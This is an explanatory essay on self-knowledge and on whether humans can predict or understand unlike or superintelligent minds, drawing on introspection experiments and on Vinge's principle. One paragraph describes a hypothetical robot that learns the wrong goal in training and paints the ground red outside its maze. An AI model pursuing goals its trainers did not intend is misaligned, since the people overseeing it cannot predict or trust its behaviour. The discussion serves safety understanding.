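# Can humans understand minds greater than or different from their own? Self-knowledge and its limits

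## Why would self-knowledge matter for understanding other minds?

Self-knowledge, as philosophers use the term, is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including other people's minds. It matters for understanding other minds because people seem to use it to interpret them. Someone who wonders why a colleague has gone quiet, whether a dog is jealous or how an artificial intelligence (AI) will take an instruction often starts by considering what they would feel or do themselves.

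Whether people should start from their own minds when trying to understand another depends on how well they know themselves and how closely the other mind resembles theirs. AI has made this a practical question. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that making an AI system safe always requires predicting that running it will lead to acceptable outcomes. They suspect that nobody can make such predictions about highly intelligent systems. Two arguments point towards this kind of pessimism. One starts from human ignorance of the human mind, and the other from the superior intelligence of the mind that people want to understand. The two are easy to confuse, but they rest on different premises and cast doubt on different kinds of knowledge.

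### Basic terms

Introspection means finding out about one's own current or very recent mental states from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives everyday examples of learning about one's own mind in other ways. A man sees his face in a mirror and realises that he is angry. A woman concludes that she must like Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it, and a friend who knew about the trips could have concluded the same.

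Self-knowledge is the wider notion because it covers all of a person's true, justified beliefs about their own mind, however they arrived at them, so the woman's conclusion about Thai food counts. People can also be wrong about their own minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kate's therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him and fails to recognize that she trusts her mother.

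A person has privileged access to a mental state when they have information about it that an otherwise equally informed observer lacks. Strict behaviourists held that people learn about their own minds only by observing behaviour, which rules out privileged access. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Knowledge* repeats a joke about this view that Ziff told in 1958, in which one behaviourist meets another in the street and says, "You feel fine! How do I feel?" The joke works because nobody needs an observer to tell them that they have a toothache. The case for privileged access to character traits is much weaker, since someone's friends may judge better than they do whether they are generous.

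Psychologists use "mindreading" to mean the ordinary ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict what they will do. For example, a driver is mindreading when he slows down because he sees a pedestrian glance over her shoulder at the kerb and thinks she intends to cross.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it plays only chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2014. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to Alan Turing's colleague I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

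### Greater minds and different minds

A mind can outperform the human mind, work differently from it, or do both. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains that one of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence simply thinks faster than people do. A human mind running a thousand times faster than usual would get far more done than any of us, but a patient observer with a transcript could recognise every step.

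Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes a program that is weaker than a human overall but searches a set of options that humans find hard to handle. Its choices can surprise people without being better than theirs. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things fit this description, so they are poor evidence that the algorithm was clever.

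Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not. An outwardly familiar mind acts as we do on intellectual tasks, while an inwardly familiar one also uses the same underlying processes. Image-recognition software often matches human judgements while using different processes. It gives most pictures the label a person would give, but a change too small for the human eye to see can alter the label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in which such software responded consistently to features of the image that people cannot see.

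Other minds can be more or less strange to us, and in different ways. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses in most respects. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that calling an AI "alien" can refer to several different properties. Another intelligence might know different things than we do, or organise what it knows through different distinctions.

Some writers deny that "greater" makes sense at all. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that we should call such minds different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to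 achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, any single score depends on how one weights them, and for each weighting there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

Evidence from language models supports this view less than one might expect. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single underlying factor can account for most of the variation in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests, compared with the 40–60% typical for humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75% for 156 models on ten tests, but warned that many of these tests measure the same thing. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports Krakauer's analysis of 39 models,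 in which the share fell from as much as 92% to roughly 64% as models specialised for reasoning appeared.

A single number ranks recent language models fairly well, but those models resemble one another and people chose the tests, so the ranking does not mean that squirrels belong on the same scale. Comparing two minds does not require a universal scale, though. A chess engine is better at chess than a novice, whatever else either can do. Even "superintelligence" needs no weighting of tasks, because a system that beats humans at nearly every task beats them under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will come about and expect systems with uneven abilities instead, but this is a forecast about AI, and the term would still be meaningful if they were right.

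### The argument from self-ignorance

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People model other minds on the pattern of their own.
2. People know their own minds poorly.
3. A model inherits the errors of its source, and these errors grow with the difference between the source and the target.
4. Therefore, human models of unlike minds are unreliable.

Suppose a manager believes that pay motivates her, when her main motive is her colleagues' approval. She will expect pay to motivate her staff, and so may misjudge them because she has misjudged herself. If she reasons about an octopus in the same way, she will still be wrong about her own motives, and she will also be wrong to assume that the octopus shares them, since it has no colleagues whose approval it could seek.

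Each premise is open to challenge. The first can be read in two ways. People might predict what others will do by consulting their beliefs about how minds work ("theory theory"), or by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation ("simulation theory"). False beliefs about oneself spoil a prediction that relies on them, but they may not spoil one made by running the process itself, just as someone can get the right sum from a calculator while being wrong about how its circuits work.

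The second premise is too sweeping. Its best-known support comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people routinely misidentify what influenced their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wilson later conceded that people do have privileged access to the causes of a response when those causes are conscious. This only partly helps the optimist, because predicting behaviour also requires knowing its unconscious causes, where Nisbett and Wilson found self-reports to be worst.

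Premise 3 contains two claims, that errors carry over and that they grow with distance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give some support for the second. They write that, plausibly, the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we fail to appreciate what it is up to, though they offer this as a reasonable expectation, not a measurement. This would be true even if people knew themselves perfectly, because a flawless account of the human mind would still be a bad account of an octopus's. Most of the difficulty in understanding very different minds may therefore come from the difference itself, and better human self-knowledge would remove only a little of it.

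### The argument from superior intelligence

The other argument does not involve self-knowledge. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents it as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could predict its decisions accurately. This claim is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did.

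The proof rules out only predictions that are both exact and consistent, which is less than its wording may suggest. Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still be better than chance. The proof also applies only in domains where one mind can be much better than another. According to Arbital, nobody can be much better at noughts and crosses than an adult who knows the basic strategies, because that adult already plays perfectly. The real world is far richer and presumably leaves enormous room for superiority.

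Perfect self-knowledge would not be enough to predict exactly what a more capable mind will do. A being that could follow every step of its own reasoning and never mistook its motives still could not predict a much stronger chess player's next move, because the move comes from reasoning that the being is unable to do. An AI system could face the same limit if it used a complete copy of its own code to design a more capable successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, it would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

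A biologist who misreads an octopus, or a user who misreads a clumsy program, may do so because they don't understand their own minds, even though neither faces a superior intelligence. Refuting the argument from self-ignorance therefore wouldn't refute the argument from superior intelligence, or vice versa. Better psychology could weaken the argument from self-ignorance, but it wouldn't let a novice foresee a grandmaster's moves.

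### Five things to know about a mind

Calling something "unpredictable" or "impossible to understand" is vague without saying what people want to know about it. There are at least five possibilities, and a car's navigation app illustrates them all.

| What one might want to know | The question for a navigation app |
|---|---|
| Its actions | Which turns will it recommend? |
| The outcomes it brings about | Where will the car end up? |
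| Its goals | What does it select routes for: the shortest time, the shortest distance, no tolls? |
| Its mechanism | How does it compute a route from the map and the traffic data? |
| Its experience | Is there anything it is like to be the app? |

A passenger who has never visited the city cannot predict which turns the car will take, but can say with some confidence that it will arrive at the address the driver typed in. The example is adapted from *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor does not know which way the car will go at any junction, yet he would not have got in without expecting to reach the airport. He would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived elsewhere in the city, even though every turn might have been different.

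Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that we can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. One of his readers replied that this is ordinary, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. The reader has a point, because the outcome is predictable whenever a system adjusts its actions until it gets the result, and a system can do that without much intelligence. But to predict the outcome, we need to know the system's target and have good reason to think the system can reach it, so a passenger who is mistaken about the driver's destination will also be wrong about where the car will end up.

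The argument from superior intelligence applies to the first row of the table. It does not by itself rule out knowledge of outcomes or goals, and an engineer may understand the mechanism of a chess program that beats her every time. The argument from self-ignorance could apply to any row, but only where people infer the answer from their own minds. They are probably most tempted to do this with goals and experience. Someone who has logged a hundred of the app's routes, or read its code, is not relying on their own mind in the same way, so fewer of their mistakes about themselves carry over.

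The app is an easy case because the driver types in its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that AI systems acquire whatever goals they have in training, which leaves room for doubt about what those goals are. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers conclude that it has learned to solve mazes, but once it is outside the maze and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground.

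## How well do people know why they act?

The case that people know their own minds poorly rests mainly on experiments in which researchers change something that affects what people do, ask them why they did it, and see whether they mention the change. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected many such results and added several new studies.

In the best known of these experiments, researchers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and, under the pretence of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When asked outright whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had found the effect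 by accident and could only guess that shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution to find was to make a pendulum by tying a weight to one cord, then catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked around the room and casually set a cord swinging. They typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, and only after persistent questioning. Others said the idea had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

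Maier also tried a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help people solve the puzzle. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson infer that even the people who correctly named the real hint may have been guessing, since they would probably have named the decoy if they had seen it.

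In another experiment, people took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. The experimenter had told them that the pill would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are the usual effects of being shocked. They accepted four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for these symptoms. When the experimenter asked why, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they put their symptoms down to the pill. Most of the others found the explanation interesting and thought it probably held for other people.

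People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's filthy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

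The researchers admitted they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But they added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Another of their caveats concerns a study in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Hardly any of the students mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. But if 10% would have given the intended answer anyway, the word pairs had no effect on about half of the students who gave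 it, and those students were right not to mention them. The experiment shows that some students missed an influence on their answers, but it doesn't show which students did.

### Would an outsider do as well?

These experiments do not show how people get their reasons right when they do. A man who says he braked because the light turned red may have observed his own decision, or he may just know, as any passenger does, that drivers brake at red lights. Psychologists can separate these possibilities with an observer comparison, in which they ask an outsider with the same evidence to explain what the person did and check whether the person's own explanation is more accurate. The same method works for any self-reports, including those a language model produces.

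Nisbett ran such a test with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the file and answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

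The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence but had no idea what had affected their other ratings. Observers, who had much less information, made nearly the same guesses as readers about every rating and were slightly more accurate about intelligence (0.98).

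Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's. They judge whether a supposed cause would plausibly have that effect, using beliefs about causes that they share with others in their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. On this theory, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there is no other plausible cause that they could mistake for it. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will therefore give the correct reason, but someone who prefers a pair of stockings because it is on the right won't, since hardly anyone believes that position affects quality.

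If this theory is correct, people apply the same shared beliefs to themselves and to others, and those beliefs cause their mistakes about both. The argument from self-ignorance would then be wrong that people misunderstand other minds because they misunderstand their own.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the correlations make it look. Each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. The "actual effects" were also differences between groups who had read different versions of the file. No reader saw both versions, so the researchers could not check anyone's report against what had happened in her own mind. Critics later argued that the researchers had used unsuitable statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed the same data, they found clear signs of access to mental processes.

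### Reasons for choices that people did not make

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that research on observer comparisons then stalled. One reviewer, Peter White, had judged the original claim untestable, partly because nobody had clearly distinguished a mental process from its product. Johansson's group wanted cases in which they could be certain that a particular person's explanation was false, and they used a card trick to produce them.

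*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% when every sign of detection was counted, including what people said in interviews afterwards. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

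Most participants explained their supposed choice without difficulty. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. This is a clear case of confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Others mentioned a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so they evidently remembered some of their real reasons.

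With 80 new participants, Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 391 explanations by computer and again found very few differences between those for real choices and those for swapped ones. These results do not show that people make up their reasons for real choices too, a possibility they raised in 2005 as the radical reading of their results. Accurate and made-up reasons may sound the same, just as a witness who misremembers a face may sound exactly like one who remembers it correctly.

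It is also unclear how many participants really failed to notice the swap. People who spot it may be too polite or too puzzled to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi et al., 2025) tested this possibility more directly with 64 people. They chose between pictures on a computer, which then displayed the chosen picture or, in 8 of 30 trials, the rejected one. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen in surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

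| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps that they picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps that they neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |

When people did not mention that a colour photograph had been swapped, they had usually noticed the swap. They seldom picked out a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not just guessing. Ten of them had said nothing about any swap during the experiment, and nine of these ten said they had thought the swaps were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had gone along with the false picture and given reasons for it. These eight were not confabulating, because they knew they had not made the choice they were explaining.

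The pupil measurements fit this account but don't settle the matter. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when people said nothing at the time. The most informative trials are the few in which people neither reported the swap nor picked it out later. With the colour photographs, only 16 such trials from 11 people had usable data, and the widening was not statistically significant. With the faces it was significant, but these people may have noticed the swap and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they were never aware of.

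Grassi and colleagues favour the explanation that people consciously detected the swaps they didn't report. Pärnamets and colleagues had also found wider pupils on unreported swaps in 2023, but they attributed this to mental effort and believed that the participants were unaware of the swaps. In their data, pupils widened more when people reported a swap than when they didn't, whereas Grassi's group found no such difference. An earlier thesis, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, also described objective markers of detection in choice blindness experiments.

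It is uncertain how far this undermines the 2005 result. Grassi's participants reported more than half the swaps, against 13% in the original, so the two situations can't have been very alike. Someone who has watched an experimenter slide a photograph across the table has better reason to doubt their memory than someone looking at a screen that might have a fault. The original experiment also used faces, which people in the new one remembered badly. Some of the "blind" participants in 2005 probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet, but it isn't known how many.

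Even when someone really misses a swap, this may reveal little about how well they know their reasons, because catching it requires remembering which picture they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people could also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people check their choices partly against what they remember doing, which is different from knowing why they preferred one face to another.

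### Measuring what mattered to people

To check whether people explain their real choices correctly, researchers need to know the actual reasons for them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, inferred these reasons from the choices themselves. In their studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 acted as observers.

Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. A table described the options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to describe it later.

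The researchers then looked for the rule that best fitted each person's choices. The standard rule gives every attribute a weight and adds up the results:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the home's score on the first attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. People often simplify this calculation. They may base the decision on one attribute or weight several equally. They may also consider only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much.

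Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. The standard rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so A is worth 0.415 and B is worth 0.405, and she leans slightly towards A. If she counted size and kitchen equally, A would come to 0.7 and B to 1.2, and she would take B. A single choice reveals little, but 100 choices usually show which weights and which method a person is using. The researchers confirmed this with simulated choosers whose weights and methods they had set.

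Only 40% of people used the standard rule in full. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably mismeasured how well people knew the weight they gave each factor.

After choosing, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each of the three shortcuts. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films.

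The task was easy for some people, which could have raised these figures. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and anyone who could name it got a perfect score. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People could also report more than which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers looked only at the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

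People knew less about their method. Depending on the experiment, between 35% and 47% described it correctly on all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The researchers then compared the choosers with observers, who each saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. They paid the observers for accuracy, which they had not done for the choosers. The choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely to name the right method.

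Nisbett and Wilson called for almost exactly this test in 1977. They knew of studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists described with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different factors in their decisions, but they put this down to training. They suggested that a stockbroker's beliefs about his neighbour's weights might predict the stockbroker's own weights as well as his self-report did. This turned out to be wrong for the kind of choices that Morris and colleagues studied.

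The choosers clearly knew something that the observers did not, but they may not have learned it by introspection. A woman who once lived in a tiny flat may know from that experience that she cares about space. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains much of the difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers with backgrounds similar to the chooser's were no better at guessing. The researchers accept that this evidence doesn't rule out the possibility.

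The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the least accurate, at 0.32. As a group, the scientists were almost exactly right about method, predicting that 36% of people would describe it correctly. So they underrated how well people knew what mattered to them, but not self-knowledge in general.

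People varied widely around these averages, with some describing their choices almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Part of the spread must be noise, because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. People's choice method, how well the fitted rule matched their choices and how well they understood the questions also made a difference, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the spread. None of the measured personal traits and abilities predicted who would do well. Questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had didn't predict it either, so feeling sure of one's reasons is poor evidence of knowing them.

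### Which influences do people know about?

People may know how much weight they give to the things they attend to, but miss the influences they never noticed. This would explain why shoppers didn't know why they preferred one pair of stockings, while renters could say quite precisely how much they cared about a kitchen. The renters had nine attributes in front of them in a table, but nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when it is presented less explicitly.

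The hypothesis is too simple, because people can notice something and still miss its influence on them. The students who named Tide could remember nearly all the word pairs. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. The people in their experiments knew that others were present but denied that this had affected them, however the researchers asked. A better version is that people know how much they are influenced by the things they treat as reasons, and hardly anyone thinks of the presence of bystanders as a reason not to help.

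One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments seems to contradict even this version. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one film and cold and intolerant in the other. Students who saw the cold version tended to find his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But his accent was the same in both films and only his manner differed, so their dislike of him had made the accent irritating, rather than the reverse. They treated the accent as a reason and were wrong about its effect. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the accent did count against him once it had begun to irritate them. The students would then have known their reason without knowing what had made it one. The experiment can't rule this out, because it did not measure how much weight each student gave to the accent.

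The type of question may matter as much as what people attend to. To say whether the crib passage made *Rabbit, Run* more moving, a reader has to predict how she would have felt without it. A renter can say how much she cared about kitchens without making such a prediction. She has also just made 100 similar choices after being told to watch how she made them, whereas the shoppers made one choice and had no such warning. Any of these differences could help explain why the renters did so much better. Attention was not enough on its own, since most of the renters still could not describe their method.

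To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test both kinds of influence on the same people. Morris and colleagues propose showing people subtle visual cues known to change choices, and asking them how their choices changed. A simpler test would be to estimate a tenth weight, for whether a home appeared first or second, and ask renters about it along with the other nine. If the hypothesis is right, they should describe the nine well and the tenth badly, even after 100 choices.

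The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) questions whether the stocking study was about introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the stockings, thought one pair looked sheerer and chose it. The position of that pair caused her choice, but it was not a step in her deliberation, so she could not have found it by introspecting. The article also argues that sceptics have mistaken other activities, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it, for introspection.

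This is a fair defence of introspection, and it fits the revised hypothesis well. It is a weaker defence of self-knowledge as a guide to behaviour, because behaviour also depends on causes that were never steps in anyone's thinking. A shopkeeper who wants to know which pair of stockings will sell would learn more from moving them around the table than from asking customers why they bought them. But a letting agent would do better to ask renters what matters to them, since they can say this better than a paid observer can work it out from a hundred of their choices.

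## How well do people know their own experience, and can they imagine another kind?

A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings still seems to know how they look to her. Even philosophers who doubt almost everything else have usually accepted this kind of knowledge. Descartes thought he might be dreaming the fire in front of him, but he was sure that he seemed to see it. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that most people make large and lasting mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully. These mistakes concern what it is like to see, feel or think, rather than what causes these experiences. He grants that a vivid pain, or a bright colour straight ahead, is hard to get wrong.

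### Emotion, vision and thought

Schwitzgebel asks his readers whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes something in the gut, and whether an emotion feels like anything more than the bodily changes that come with it. He finds that most people can't answer these questions as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has. When his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he looks inward, finds no anger and sincerely says so. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that she is better at reading his face than he is at introspecting.

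The dishes example informally compares a man's judgment of his own anger with an observer's, and the observer's was more accurate. But he may have been angry without feeling it, in which case he was right about his experience and wrong only about his emotion. Some of the questions about joy may have no clear answer. Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, suggests that the feelings people call boredom, anxiety and irritation may overlap, so someone who can't say which of them she feels may not be overlooking anything in her experience.

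Vision is a better test, and you can try it with a pack of cards. First you look at your desk and judge how much of it appears sharp at once. Most people tell Schwitzgebel that a fairly wide area does, perhaps a square foot. Then you draw a card without looking at it, fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, and hold the card at arm's length, just outside your field of view. You move it slowly towards the centre without letting your eyes follow it, and notice when you can tell its colour, suit and value.

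Most people have to bring a playing card almost to the centre of their view before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only within a degree or two of where it is pointing, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. A region of sharp vision 30 degrees across would have more than 200 times that area.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's card test measures what people can identify, not what they experience. The brain might fill in the rest of the scene from memory and expectation, so that the whole desk looks sharp even where the eye picks up very little. Schwitzgebel accepts this and proposes a second exercise, in which people let their eyes wander over a book cover while thinking about how the parts they are not looking at appear. Most of the people who try this with him conclude, to their surprise, that things become much less clear only a few degrees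 from the centre. He suspects that they had earlier looked straight at the stapler, the pen and the wood grain, one at a time, and inferred that everything was clear at once. Someone could make the same mistake about a refrigerator light, concluding that it is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

Bayne points out that these people correct their mistake by introspecting. Nobody holding the card off to one side reports seeing it in sharp detail. Their mistake was a general belief about their vision, formed from many glances, and he hardly counts such beliefs as introspection. His reply defends introspection of a single experience as it happens. But when people describe what seeing is like, they usually report general beliefs of this kind, and many have held a false one all their lives.

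The last example is thought. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week on questions such as whether thinking has a feel of its own. Thoughts often come with mental pictures, silent words or a feeling of confidence, and the philosophers wanted to know whether thinking feels like anything beyond these. Readers can test this by thinking of the Prince of Wales, ignoring any image or inner speech, and seeing whether they notice anything else. At the end of the week, 17 participants said thought does have its own feel and 8 said it does not. Schwitzgebel, who was there, recalls that only he and one other person said they didn't know.

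Either thought has its own feel and the eight looked for it without success while experiencing it all week, or the other 17 believed they had a kind of experience that does not exist.

### Arguing from disagreement

Morris and colleagues could compare what renters said about their choices with the choices themselves. Nobody can do this for experience, because no instrument displays what a person is experiencing. Schwitzgebel argues from disagreement instead:

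1. People who introspect carefully give incompatible descriptions of some basic feature of experience.
2. Their experiences do not differ in the way their descriptions do.
3. They disagree about experience, and not just about words.
4. Therefore, some of them are badly wrong about their own experience.

Schwitzgebel does not need to know who is wrong. If the premises hold for the seminar, at least 8 of the 25 people who took a side were mistaken, and 17 were if the minority was right. The same goes for vision. If the whole desk does look sharp at once, then Schwitzgebel and everyone he has persuaded have made a large error by introspecting, which also supports his conclusion.

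One way to reject the second premise is to say that everyone is right about themselves because people's experiences differ. Schwitzgebel replies that people who disagree about thought behave much alike and have much the same physiology, so it would be strange if their experiences were so different. He compares this to human livers, which vary, though nobody has one made of rubber. Bayne, though more optimistic about introspection, agrees with him on this point. Another way is to say that looking inward changes the experience, so that each description is true while the person is giving it. But then introspection would reveal little about experience at other times, and the people who now say they were wrong about the desk would have been right the first time.

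The third premise is weaker, at least for thought. According to Bayne, some philosophers may apply the word "experience" only to things that resemble sensations, while others use it more broadly. The two groups could then agree about what they find when they introspect. This explanation works less well for vision, since someone who changes her mind about the desk after a few minutes has probably not changed what she means by "sharp". The desk example is therefore better evidence for Schwitzgebel than the seminar example.

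### How far the errors spread

Schwitzgebel concludes from cases like these that introspection of current experience is misleading in general. He says that optimists bias the debate by always choosing pain and bright colours as their examples. Bayne replies that generalising only from the hard cases is biased too, and that we first need to know what makes them hard.

Bayne suggests that introspective judgements are more secure when a judgement about the outside world backs them up. Someone looking at a ripe tomato is ready to judge both that a red tomato is in front of her and that she is experiencing one. Someone who merely imagines a tomato has only the judgement about her experience. This fits the fact that people find it very hard to say how detailed their mental images are, or whether the edges of an image have any colour.

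If Bayne is right, many of the secure judgements are poor evidence of privileged access. A bystander who can see the tomato knows roughly what the other person is experiencing. Schwitzgebel suspects that he partly works out what his food tastes like from knowing what is in it. He knows his burrito contains cheese, so he says it tastes "cheesy", without a clear idea of what that involves. Pain is a better case for the optimist, because a bystander cannot see a toothache.

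Smithies (2013), in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are often wrong about their experience, but denies that this puts introspection on a par with the senses. Someone who dreams of a fire falsely believes there is a fire, and her evidence supports that belief. Smithies argues that nobody's evidence can support a false belief about their own experience, because the experience is itself the evidence. Suppose members of a club show a newcomer a glowing poker, as if to burn him, but press ice against his neck instead. He believes that he feels burning heat, but his sensation is one of cold, so he has evidence that his neck feels cold and fails to use it.

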